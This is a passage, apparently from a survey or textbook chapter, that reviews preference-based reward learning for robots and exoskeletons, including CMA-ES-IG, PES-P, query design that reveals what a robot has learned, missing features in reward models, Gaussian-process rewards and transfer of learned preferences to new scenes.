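CoSpar does not scale directly to many settings because it keeps a covariance for every pair of gaits in the library. Six settings with ten values each would give a million gaits and a trillion covariances. A successor, LineCoSpar, handles larger libraries. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020), it tuned six gait settings for six able-bodied people, with 30 trials each. As the sessions went on, it tried more gaits in the regions people had preferred.

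### Asking where the best behaviour lies

CoSpar does not calculate how informative a comparison will be. Thatte, Duan and Geyer (2017), in *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer to Train Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Systems*, introduced a method that does, called Predictive Entropy Search with Preferences (PES-P). It chooses the pair of behaviours whose comparison should reveal most about x*, the location of the best behaviour:

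$$I(x^*; r \mid Q) = H(r \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{x^*}\big[H(r \mid Q, x^*)\big]$$

This is the earlier formula for information gain with x* in place of the weights ω, and the two gains can differ greatly. In an earlier example, everyone who liked both speed and height had the same best handover, (1, 1). Once the robot knows that a person likes both, it can learn nothing more about x* by asking questions, although many questions could still teach it more about ω.

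The second term in the formula is hard to compute because the robot must predict how the person would answer if the best behaviour were x*. PES-P draws 12 reward functions from the posterior and finds the peak of each. It then treats each peak in turn as x* and adjusts the posterior to match. The adjustment requires the peak to be a local maximum, to beat every behaviour already tried, and to beat the average of the two in the new query. PES-P favours queries whose answers it cannot predict now but could predict given x*. Choosing each query takes about five seconds.

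Thatte and colleagues compared PES-P with two other ways of choosing pairs: random sampling spread across the settings, and expected improvement, a standard rule in Bayesian optimisation that favours behaviours likely to beat the current best. In simulated problems with two to four settings, PES-P eventually found better behaviours than both. With five settings, it did no better than random sampling, which they attribute to using only 12 samples.

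They then ran a pilot study in which seven people without amputations walked on a treadmill wearing a powered prosthetic leg, attached through a modified knee brace. Each method used 50 comparisons to tune the strengths of three simulated muscles that controlled the knee. With ten seconds of walking on each setting, this took about 17 minutes per method. Afterwards, the participants rated the three final settings from 1 to 5, doing so six times to cover every order.

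| | PES-P | Random sampling | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rating | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean rating | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

PES-P gave more consistent results than random sampling, but the advantage was modest, with only seven participants. It also settled on its final answer sooner, but expected improvement settled earliest of all and received the lowest ratings, so settling early does not in itself indicate success. Thatte and colleagues explain that expected improvement ignores how hard it is to compare similar settings, so it often selects them for comparison. The same difficulty limits CMA-ES when its search distribution narrows.

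### CMA-ES-IG step by step

Dennler and colleagues designed CMA-ES-IG to avoid queries made up of similar motions while still showing better motions over time. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw many samples from the CMA-ES search distribution.
2. Use K-means clustering to divide them into K groups. K-means repeatedly assigns each sample to the nearest group centre and moves each centre to the average of its group. The final averages are called centroids.
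3. Show the person the K trajectories at the centroids, or the nearest ones available.
4. Update the posterior over ω with the person's ranking, using Bayes' rule and the Plackett–Luce model.
5. Use the same ranking to update the search distribution, as in ordinary CMA-ES.

The algorithm uses the search distribution, not the posterior, to choose which motions the person sees. The posterior provides an estimate of the weights, which the robot can use to pick its predicted best motion or to plan in a new situation. Despite the "IG" in its name, the algorithm does not calculate information gain.

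Clustering takes less computation than maximising information gain, but it is only a partial substitute. Information gain favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily, and clustering addresses only how easy the question is. A robot that has already learned that a person likes speed may still show them three handovers that differ mainly in speed. Clustering also can't guarantee that the person will find the question easy, because two handovers can be far apart in features the person doesn't care about.

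The 2024 report by Dennler and colleagues describes the method differently. The robot looks for the set of samples with the highest information gain, and approximates this search by choosing medoids. A medoid is the sample that best represents its group, unlike a centroid, which is an average and may not match any sample.

### How distinct the centroids are

K-means places the centroids in different parts of the search distribution, so two of them are rarely close together, whereas independent draws can be nearly identical by chance. With two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, three centroids computed from a large sample form a triangle with sides of 1.80. In three independent draws, the closest pair is less than half that distance apart more than 40% of the time.

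With more features, near-duplicates become rare even without clustering. In the handover study, which had four features and three trajectories per query, about 5% of independent draws would contain a pair that close if the search distribution were round. Meanwhile, averaging pulls the centroids towards the mean of the search distribution:

| Features | Average distance between two independent draws | Distance between three centroids |
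|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 1.80 |
| 32 | 7.94 | 1.80 |

These figures are for a round search distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a very large sample. With fewer samples, the centroids would be further apart, and medoids would be pulled inward less. Clustering therefore protects against near-identical motions, but with many features it can make a typical pair more alike.

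When Dennler and colleagues varied the initial step size of the search, CMA-ES-IG tended to do better with larger values and plain CMA-ES with smaller ones. This fits the calculation above, because a larger step size would compensate for centroids that lie too close to the mean.

### Better motions during teaching

Query quality, the average true reward of the trajectories shown, is where CMA-ES-IG had its clearest advantage in simulation. The experiment was the one with 30 rankings of four trajectories, and the figures are averages over the whole run:

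| Features | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

CMA-ES-IG's advantage over CMA-ES was statistically significant in every row. In the four simulated robot tasks, CMA-ES-IG was also ahead by 0.08 or 0.09.

Information gain scores about zero for query quality because it spreads trajectories evenly around the centre of the feature space. For a linear reward, query quality equals the true weights multiplied by the query's average features. These average features are about zero, so the average reward is also about zero, whatever the person's true weights. Early on, such a query can contain one very good motion and one very bad one. As the estimate improves, even the best motion shown becomes mediocre, for the geometric reason given earlier.

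Dennler and colleagues attribute CMA-ES-IG's advantage over plain CMA-ES to fewer ranking mistakes, because people can tell its trajectories apart more easily, but they do not report how many mistakes the simulated people made. The higher quality could also arise because the centroids lie close to the mean of the search distribution. Suppose there are 32 features, the true weights have length 1, and the mean points in the right direction and has a reward of 0.8. If the standard deviation is 0.2 per feature, a typical draw has length 1.39 and lies outside the ball of allowed features. Moving it to the nearest allowed point reduces its reward to about 0.58. A centroid is likely to stay inside the ball and keep a reward near 0.8. If the simulation handled infeasible draws this way, CMA-ES-IG would score higher even if nobody made a ranking mistake.

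It is also unclear which version of the method produced these figures. The 2024 report describes medoids and the later paper describes centroids, but their quality figures for 16 and 32 features are the same after rounding.

### Fourteen people and two robots

The handover study with the JACO arm also included Blossom, a small tabletop robot that moves its head to express emotion. The same 14 people taught the arm its three handovers and taught Blossom to look happy, sad and angry. Each person used all three methods of choosing queries on each robot, one per task, in random order and without knowing the methods' names.

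After each task, participants rated how much the robot had adapted to them and how easy it was to teach. After each robot, they ranked the three methods. The averages over both robots were:

| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived adaptation | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall rank (0 = worst, 2 = best) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The main text says that the ratings ran from 0 to 8, while the appendix describes a scale from 1 to 7.

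Participants rated CMA-ES-IG as more adaptive than information gain (p = 0.009) and CMA-ES (p = 0.033). They found it easier to use than CMA-ES (p = 0.016), but its lead over information gain was not significant. It also ranked higher overall than CMA-ES (p = 0.022) and information gain (p = 0.009). The four comparisons that tested the researchers' main hypotheses remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests.

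This pattern fits the reasoning behind the method. Participants had more trouble ranking the similar motions from plain CMA-ES, and saw less progress in the widely spread motions from information gain. They rated information gain lowest for adaptation even though they could ask to see the robot's predicted best motion. Showing progress only on request may therefore not be enough, though the papers do not report how often participants asked.

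The study measured how people felt about teaching, not how good the final motions were. Nobody knew the participants' true reward weights, and the participants did not compare the final motions. A person could therefore enjoy teaching with CMA-ES-IG and still end up with a worse handover than information gain would have found. The exoskeleton and prosthesis studies were more direct, since people judged the final settings by walking with them.

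Participants also used each method for only five minutes before rating it, according to the 2024 report. Watching three nine-second handovers takes 27 seconds, so someone who watched every motion in full could complete at most 11 rankings, compared with 30 in the simulations. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether people's opinions would change once information gain had a more accurate estimate, or once the CMA-ES search distribution had narrowed.

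The participants were university students aged 19 to 32, although the robots are meant to assist people who may have limited mobility. Both robots chose from recorded motions (1,000 handovers and 1,500 gestures) and showed the ones nearest to the points the algorithm proposed. Where recordings are sparse, the motions nearest to widely separated centroids may look alike. Dennler and colleagues acknowledge that collecting a large and varied set of good motions takes substantial resources. The 2024 and later papers report the same scores from the same 14 people, so they count as one study.

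### Questions that show what the robot has learned

Showing better motions is one way to let a person see progress. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, directly model what a person would infer from the robot's questions. In their example, a robot knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it asks the person to compare a low motion that stacks the dishes with a high motion that puts them somewhere else. The person concludes that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

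For each plausible ω in the posterior, Habibian and colleagues find the best trajectory. They then summarise what the robot has learned by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these trajectories' features. A feature with a small standard deviation is one that the robot is sure about. They assume that people expect a question to look like this summary:

$$P(Q \mid \mu, \sigma) \propto \exp\!\big(-\|\mu_Q - \mu\|^2 - \|\sigma_Q - \sigma\|^2\big)$$

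where μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and standard deviation of the features in the question. The person uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the last few questions to what the robot must have learned. The robot then picks the question that maximises

$$I(\omega; r \mid Q) + \lambda\, b_H$$

Here b_H is the probability that the person would assign to the robot's actual state of learning, and λ sets the weight given to the robot being understood. As the robot learns more, any question yields less information gain, so the robot's choice of question depends increasingly on the second term.

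In the earlier cup example, the plausible weights were (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the best handovers had those same features. The summary is a mean of (0.7, 0.7) and a standard deviation of (0.1, 0.1). A question that shows these two handovers matches it exactly. The most informative question, with handovers at (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), has a mean of (0, 0) and a standard deviation of (0.71, 0.71). Under the model, a robot that had learned this much would be 5.6 times less likely to ask this question than the matching one. The maximum-regret rule would choose the matching pair, so it can also reveal the robot's progress, although it was not designed to.

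Habibian and colleagues first tested the model online by showing 50 people videos of questions chosen to be as revealing as possible. Viewers correctly identified which features the robot was unsure about. In simulations, questions chosen only for information gain revealed no more than random questions, and questions chosen only to be revealing taught the robot no faster than random ones. With the combined rule, the robot learned as quickly as with information gain, and its questions revealed about as much as those chosen only to be revealing. But the simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the model assumes, which favours the rules based on that model.

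Ten people then taught a physical Fetch arm three tasks, with eight questions per task. They found the combined rule's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused than information-gain questions (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of the final motions did not differ significantly between the two rules, but with only ten people, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

A follow-up with ten more people tested whether they could tell what the robot had learned. The robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and how far back to place it, but the researchers secretly prevented it from learning the cup preference. After 12 information-gain questions, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences. With the combined rule, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the distance but not the cup (p < 0.001).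 This is stronger evidence than a general rating of adaptation, because the researchers knew what the robot had learned and could check participants' answers.

CMA-ES-IG shows people that the robot is improving, but not necessarily what it still has to learn. Its search distribution can stay wide along a feature after the posterior has narrowed there, especially when there are many features and the covariance adapts slowly. Habibian and colleagues' rule can show which features the robot has already learned about, but it has to find the best trajectory for many sampled weights. They tested it on hand-designed features, and people may not be able to tell what each feature means when a neural network has learned the features. Dennler and colleagues compared CMA-ES-IG only with plain CMA-ES and information gain, so their study doesn't show whether people would prefer it to Habibian and colleagues'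 rule.

### Newer ways to combine the two

Recent work continues to combine posteriors with search to reduce the number of trials people go through. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* separates the two stages that CMA-ES-IG runs together. It first uses its model of how control policies affect people to choose queries and learn the reward, then searches for the best policy in the model without further trials. This suits assistive devices, where each trial can require physical effort and measurements of the body. However, the final policy depends on how well the model predicts outcomes that the person has not experienced.

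*Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) tries to reduce the number of trials by starting Bayesian optimisation from a prior learned from models of users. This resembles starting a reward posterior from a demonstration, except that the initial information comes from other, modelled users. Recent papers on preferential Bayesian optimisation itself include *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) and *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026). The second deals with settings that can make a system fail before the person has anything to compare, a problem that rankings alone don't solve.

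## Missing features and changed situations

In one test of SortCMA, Keselman and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to wait before crossing a stream of pedestrians and to pass behind people where possible. Suppose a robot with this task measures only its average speed and its smallest distance from anyone. Passing one metre in front of a pedestrian and passing one metre behind at the same average speed then give the same feature vector. Any reward weights give both paths the same reward, so the choice model predicts that the person comparing them will pick each with probability 0.5.

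If the person picks the path behind 20 times out of 20, the probability of those answers is about one in a million under every ω. Bayes' rule rescales the total probability to 1, which hides the poor fit, and the posterior is unchanged. A robot that chooses queries by information gain would never ask this question, because the expected gain is zero.

### Confidence in the wrong weights

A missing feature does more harm when it is correlated with a measured one. Paths that pass behind people tend to be slower because the robot has to wait. Suppose a person's true reward is the robot's speed, plus 3 if it passes behind people. In every query, one robot waits and passes behind, while the other cuts in front and is one unit faster. The slower robot's reward is higher by 2, so with β = 1 the person picks it 88% of the time.

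If the robot measures only speed, a speed weight of −2 fits these answers perfectly, although the true weight is +1. After 100 answers, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.3, so it assigns almost all its probability to a preference for slow movement. The robot may then cross slowly in front of people, although this person dislikes both slow movement and the robot crossing in front of people.

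The weights the robot converges to depend on the queries. If the faster robot passes behind in half of them, the person picks the faster robot 98% of the time in that half and 12% of the time in the other. That averages to 55%, which gives an estimated speed weight of 0.2. In general, as answers accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the weights whose predictions are closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the person's answers to the queries asked.

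Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such errors systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, and found that irrelevant features, mistaken preferences and an incomplete view of the robot's state can all make them worse. A robot that optimises the wrong reward then behaves in ways unlike anything in its training data, with a high learned reward but a low true one.

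### Detecting that no weights fit

A standard posterior compares the candidate weights but doesn't test whether any of them is right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) adds that test by inferring the rationality coefficient β together with the weights. For example, a person may keep pushing a robot arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table. If the robot has no feature for distance from the table, the pushes look nearly random under all weights, and the probability shifts towards low values of β. The robot can then treat the person's input with caution.

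Bobu and colleagues tested this with demonstrations and physical corrections, and they expect the principle to apply to other kinds of feedback. With rankings, the robot would have to fix the length of ω, because rankings determine only the product βω. If the speed weight in the earlier example can only be 1 or −1, the second set of queries gives β = 0.2, a useful warning, but the first set gives β = 2 and no warning, because the wrong weight reproduces the answers perfectly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that the robot may need much more input before every hypothesis fails to explain some of it.

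A low β could also mean that the person is careless. Repeating a few questions would help to distinguish carelessness from a missing feature, as long as the person judges the motions afresh. In the second set of queries, the person with the missing feature would give the same answer twice 79% of the time for one type of pair and 96% for the other. A person who really had a speed weight of 0.2 would repeat their answer only about half the time.

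### When direct search avoids the problem

SortCMA varies the settings of the robot's controller, and the person judges the whole motion that results. If some settings make the robot wait and pass behind people, the person can rank those motions first without anyone defining "behind" as a feature. However, if no setting makes the robot wait, ranking cannot produce that behaviour.

CMA-ES loses the ability to account for missing features when it searches a feature space instead of the controller's settings. In the handover study by Dennler and colleagues, every method searched the same four numbers from an autoencoder. If two handovers tilt the cup differently but have the same four numbers, none of the methods can learn to choose between them. A preference about tilt then acts like noise in the rankings, or biases the search if tilt varies with one of the four numbers. An autoencoder keeps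 the information it needs to reconstruct a motion, which may not include small differences that people care about.

The simulations by Dennler and colleagues could not reveal this problem because the simulated people's rewards depended only on the features. Real participants may have cared about other things, but the questionnaires measured their experience of teaching, not whether the features captured what they wanted.

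### Robots crossing a crowd

Keselman and colleagues compared SortCMA with reward learning in SocNavBench, a simulator that replays the recorded paths of real pedestrians. The robot's social-forces controller has 12 parameters and steers as if the goal pulled the robot and people pushed it away. The simulator reports many measures, from path length to distance from pedestrians, but does not define which behaviour is best.

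The researchers wrote down a goal for each of four crowded scenes:

- **Hotel:** wait to cross, and go behind people when possible.
- **Zara:** follow the crowd, then wait before crossing.
- **ETH:** use the inner lane without hitting anyone.
- **Univ:** move safely through the crowd.

They then compared four ways of setting the parameters. The default settings came from research on how pedestrians move in crowds. A second version maximised a hand-written formula that combined six measures, including travel time and distance from pedestrians. For the reward-learning baseline, the researchers answered pairwise queries chosen by an earlier Gaussian-process method, fitted a regularised logistic regression to the simulator's measures, and picked the settings with the highest predicted reward. The fourth version used SortCMA. The optimisers could use up to 165 trajectories, and the researchers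 tuned each scene separately.

The 113 online participants whose answers Keselman and colleagues analysed ranked the four robots in each scene. The table shows how many placed the SortCMA robot above each alternative:

| Scene | Above the reward-learning baseline | Above the hand-written formula | Above the default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 87% | 45% | 77% |
| Zara | 91% | 68% | 81% |
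| Univ | 55% | 27% | 31% |
| ETH | 64% | 27% | 19% |

In every scene, most participants ranked SortCMA above the reward-learning baseline, though the 55% who did so in Univ is compatible with an even split (95% interval 45% to 64%). However, the baseline was weak. Between 66% and 88% of participants also ranked the default robot above it, so tuning with the baseline gave worse results than not tuning.

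Against the other two alternatives, the SortCMA robot ranked high in Zara and low in Univ and ETH. The low ranks do not necessarily mean that the search failed, because the ranking videos did not mark collisions and the participants may not have wanted the same thing as the researchers.

The comparison has other limits. Each method produced only one robot per scene, so the intervals reflect differences between participants but not variation between tuning runs. The methods were given the same number of trajectories but probably not the same number of human comparisons. SortCMA can need 390 comparisons to rank 165 trajectories, whereas showing each trajectory in only one pair takes 82. When two motions looked the same, the researchers let the hand-written formula decide, so SortCMA relied partly on a designed reward.

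The baseline was also not a full Bayesian method. If its regularisation penalised squared weights, as is common, the logistic regression found only the peak of a posterior with a Gaussian prior. Averaging over the whole posterior might have led to better settings, as it did for Brown and colleagues in the Enduro racing game, but it could not have supplied a missing feature.

### Refitting a reward to the same answers

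Keselman and colleagues also fitted a linear reward to the answers they had given during the SortCMA search, using all the simulator's measures as features, and then searched for the settings with the highest learned reward. In all four scenes, the resulting robot failed to reproduce the behaviour they had tuned. In the example they show, it did not reach its goal.

This is better evidence of a problem with the reward model than the comparison with the baseline, because the reward came from the same answers that had led SortCMA to the desired behaviour. It suggests that no linear combination of these measures could describe what the researchers wanted. But it does not show whether a feature was missing or whether the reward needed to be a nonlinear function of the existing ones. For instance, a robot that should keep a moderate distance from people needs a reward that rises with distance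 and then falls.

The search data could also have caused the failure. Once nearly all candidates in a generation reach the goal, comparisons between them provide almost no evidence about how much reaching it matters. An optimiser can then find settings that score well on the other measures but never reach the goal, a failure of the kind Tien and colleagues describe. Adding a few comparisons with robots that fail to reach the goal and refitting the reward would test this explanation.

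### Gaussian-process rewards

Bayesian methods can learn rewards that are not linear in the features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) replaces ω·Φ(ξ) with f(Φ(ξ)), where f can be almost any smooth function. The method gives f a Gaussian-process prior, as in preferential Bayesian optimisation, and sets f to zero at one arbitrary feature vector because comparisons cannot determine a constant offset. The robot updates its distribution over f after each comparison and chooses the next comparison by information gain.

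The Gaussian process method was tested in three simulations: driving, tossing an object into a basket, and a swimming robot with ten features. When the simulated person's reward was a quadratic function of the features, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear model. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster. The Gaussian process caught up in the driving and tossing tasks, but in the swimming task it was still behind after 200 queries. Because it is more flexible, the Gaussian process needs more answers than the linear model when there are many features and the reward is linear.

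Ten people then taught a Fetch arm a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person privately gave the targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which also served as the two features. Each person answered 15 comparisons per method and five more that tested the learned rewards:

| | Gaussian process, information gain | Linear reward, information gain | Gaussian process, random queries |
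|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers predicted correctly | 74% | 62% | 62% |
| Average rating of the final shot (1 to 9) | 6.9 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

The Gaussian process with information gain did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05). But the task suited it, because a linear reward is always highest at the edge of the range of speeds and angles, so it cannot represent a preference for a target in the middle. The result shows how much worse a method can do when its reward model has the wrong shape, but not how often real preferences peak in the middle of a range.

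A Gaussian process still gives equal rewards to two motions with equal features, so it cannot distinguish passing in front from passing behind if the robot measures only speed and distance. The mini-golf robot avoided this problem because its features were its control inputs, which determined where the ball went, and people judged the whole shot, including targets that the robot could not represent. A Bayesian method can therefore avoid missing features as SortCMA does, by treating the reward as a function of the controller's settings.

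This method works best with few settings. Bıyık and colleagues note that it takes more computation as the number of features or answers grows. Choosing a query took about 80 seconds on average, even from 1,000 stored trajectories, so 30 queries would add 40 minutes to a session.

A faster variant, designed to find the best motion instead of learning the whole reward, chooses a query in 0.12 seconds. One of the two trajectories is always the robot's current predicted best, so the robot only has to search for the other, and the person sees a promising motion in every query. In simulation, this variant had the lowest regret early in the driving task, but the slower method overtook it, probably because the variant explored too little. In the swimming task, the variant stayed ahead for all 200 queries. The simulated rewards in this test came from the Gaussian-process prior, which favours methods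 that use this prior.

### Learning the missing feature from people

Including every feature that anyone might care about would create more weights than can be learned from a few dozen rankings. Neural networks can learn from raw states, and *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses rewards learned without predefined features. However, Bıyık and colleagues point out that neural rewards typically need tens of thousands of preference queries.

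Having the person teach the missing feature directly can take much less effort. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) does this with feature traces. When the robot cannot explain the person's input, the person guides the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from just above a laptop to far away from it. Because the feature should change steadily along the trace, the trace orders all its states. A trace of 50 states therefore gives 1,225 ordered pairs, compared with three from a ranking of three handovers. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) also uses direct teaching. In its online variant, the person corrects the robot during a task and teaches the missing feature before the robot updates its reward.

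Traces can be ambiguous, because moving the arm away from the laptop may also bring it closer to the person or change its height. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) therefore lets people move objects in addition to the robot. If someone moves the laptop while the robot's motion stays the same, only the laptop's position can explain the edit. The person can also stop as soon as the scene becomes acceptable, which indicates how much the preference matters relative to the penalty for moving.

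Language can identify a feature even more directly. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a person corrects the robot with a sentence, for example by asking it not to spill coffee on the laptop. If no existing feature covers the request, a language model adds distance from the laptop as a feature. It then broadens this to distance from electronics and removes features that no longer matter. The language model also writes the code that computes each new feature.

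Tests in a small grid world show why adding features is not enough. An earlier method that can only add them reached a normalised reward of 1.00, the best possible, when a feature was missing, but only 0.59 when the robot had to broaden an existing feature. The full method achieved higher rewards than single-operation methods across the experiments, which also included a robot arm and corrections from real people. The robot learned its weights from demonstrations in these tests, but a posterior updated from rankings could use the same features.

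Two other 2026 methods address features that the robot measures but the person may have neglected. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that a demonstration cannot show whether the person considered a feature unimportant or overlooked it. *Asking Smarter Questions* first corrects the posterior so that neglect does not count as evidence of indifference, then looks for neglected features and directs its preference queries at them. It assumes a list of candidate features, so it could ask about distance from the laptop only if that distance were already on the list.

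Robots can also learn one set of features for many people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) trains one encoder on trajectories from all users, freezes it, and fits a separate reward for each group of users with similar preferences. This helps when each person gives only a few noisy answers. But the encoder learns from unlabelled trajectories, with no information about which details to keep, so it can lose the same details as an autoencoder trained for one person.

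### The same preferences in a new room

Suppose a person wants the robot to keep the cup away from their laptop, which stands to the left of the arm. A robot with a weight on distance from the laptop can measure that distance in another room and plan a new path. A search that found only one good trajectory, passing on the right, gives the robot no basis for planning a new one. If the laptop in the new room stands on the right, repeating that trajectory carries the cup over it.

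Learned weights transfer only if the features describe what the person cares about. If the robot had measured sideways position instead of distance from the laptop, it would have learned a preference for passing on the right and made the same mistake as the search. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar failure in CoinRun, a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Agents trained in the game can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, because both behaviours look the same in the training levels.

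A set of controller parameters can transfer better than a single trajectory. The 12 parameters in the pedestrian study determine how strongly the robot reacts to its surroundings, so the same settings produce a new path when the pedestrians move. But the person ranking the trajectories has judged those settings only in the scene where the search took place, and Keselman and colleagues did not report how settings tuned in one scene worked in another. A Gaussian process over control inputs is also fitted to one scene. If someone rearranged the mini-golf targets, the learned reward for each speed and angle would no longer be correct.

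There is more evidence of transfer for learned rewards. The Fetch robots people trained with DemPref worked in a rearranged scene, and Ellis and colleagues transferred rewards from one simulated robot arm to another. However, Wilde and colleagues' mobile robot learned little about areas its training route did not cross.

Dennler and colleagues used task-specific features, which restrict transfer further. They trained one autoencoder for handovers, with four features, and another for the Blossom robot's gestures, with six, so weights learned for handovers have no meaning for gestures. They leave features that work across tasks to future research. Within the handover task, participants taught each object separately with a different method, so the study did not test whether preferences about a cup carried over to a spoon.

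The posterior's width is not a reliable warning that a situation has changed. In the earlier speed example, the robot became almost certain that the person wanted slow motion. If it moves to a corridor where nobody crosses its path, only speed matters, and the person picks the faster of two robots 73% of the time. After 100 old answers that mostly favoured the slower robot, the robot needs about 165 new ones before its estimated speed weight rises above zero. Old rankings gradually lose their influence on CMA-ES, so it could adapt sooner if its step size has not become too small. The robot could also discount old answers, but it would then lose whatever it had correctly learned from them.

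### Tuning one controller for several scenes

One way to find settings that work in many places is to judge them in many places during the search. People would struggle to compare two controllers across four videos each, so Keselman and colleagues considered showing one scene at a time. They tested the idea without people, using the hand-written formula to rank the candidates under three schedules:

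| Schedule | How the search evaluated the candidates |
|---|---|
| Global | total cost across all four scenes |
| Local | a separate search for each scene, with the four costs added afterwards |
| Batch | the scenes in shuffled order, one after another |

The cost fell under all three schedules and ended at similar levels. On this formula, one shared group of settings did about as well as four separate groups, and cycling through the scenes worked about as well as evaluating them all at once. Shih, who worked on SortCMA, reports the same test in her thesis and concludes that batches are a viable way for a person to tune one controller for several scenes.

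Finding settings that work across scenes may be harder with people's rankings than with the formula's. The formula measured the same six things in every scene and always gave consistent answers, whereas the researchers had a different goal for each scene. If one scene favours waiting and the next favours keeping pace with the crowd, successive generations could pull the search in opposite directions and shrink its step size. The shared settings were also tuned on all four scenes, so the test does not show how they would perform in a new one.
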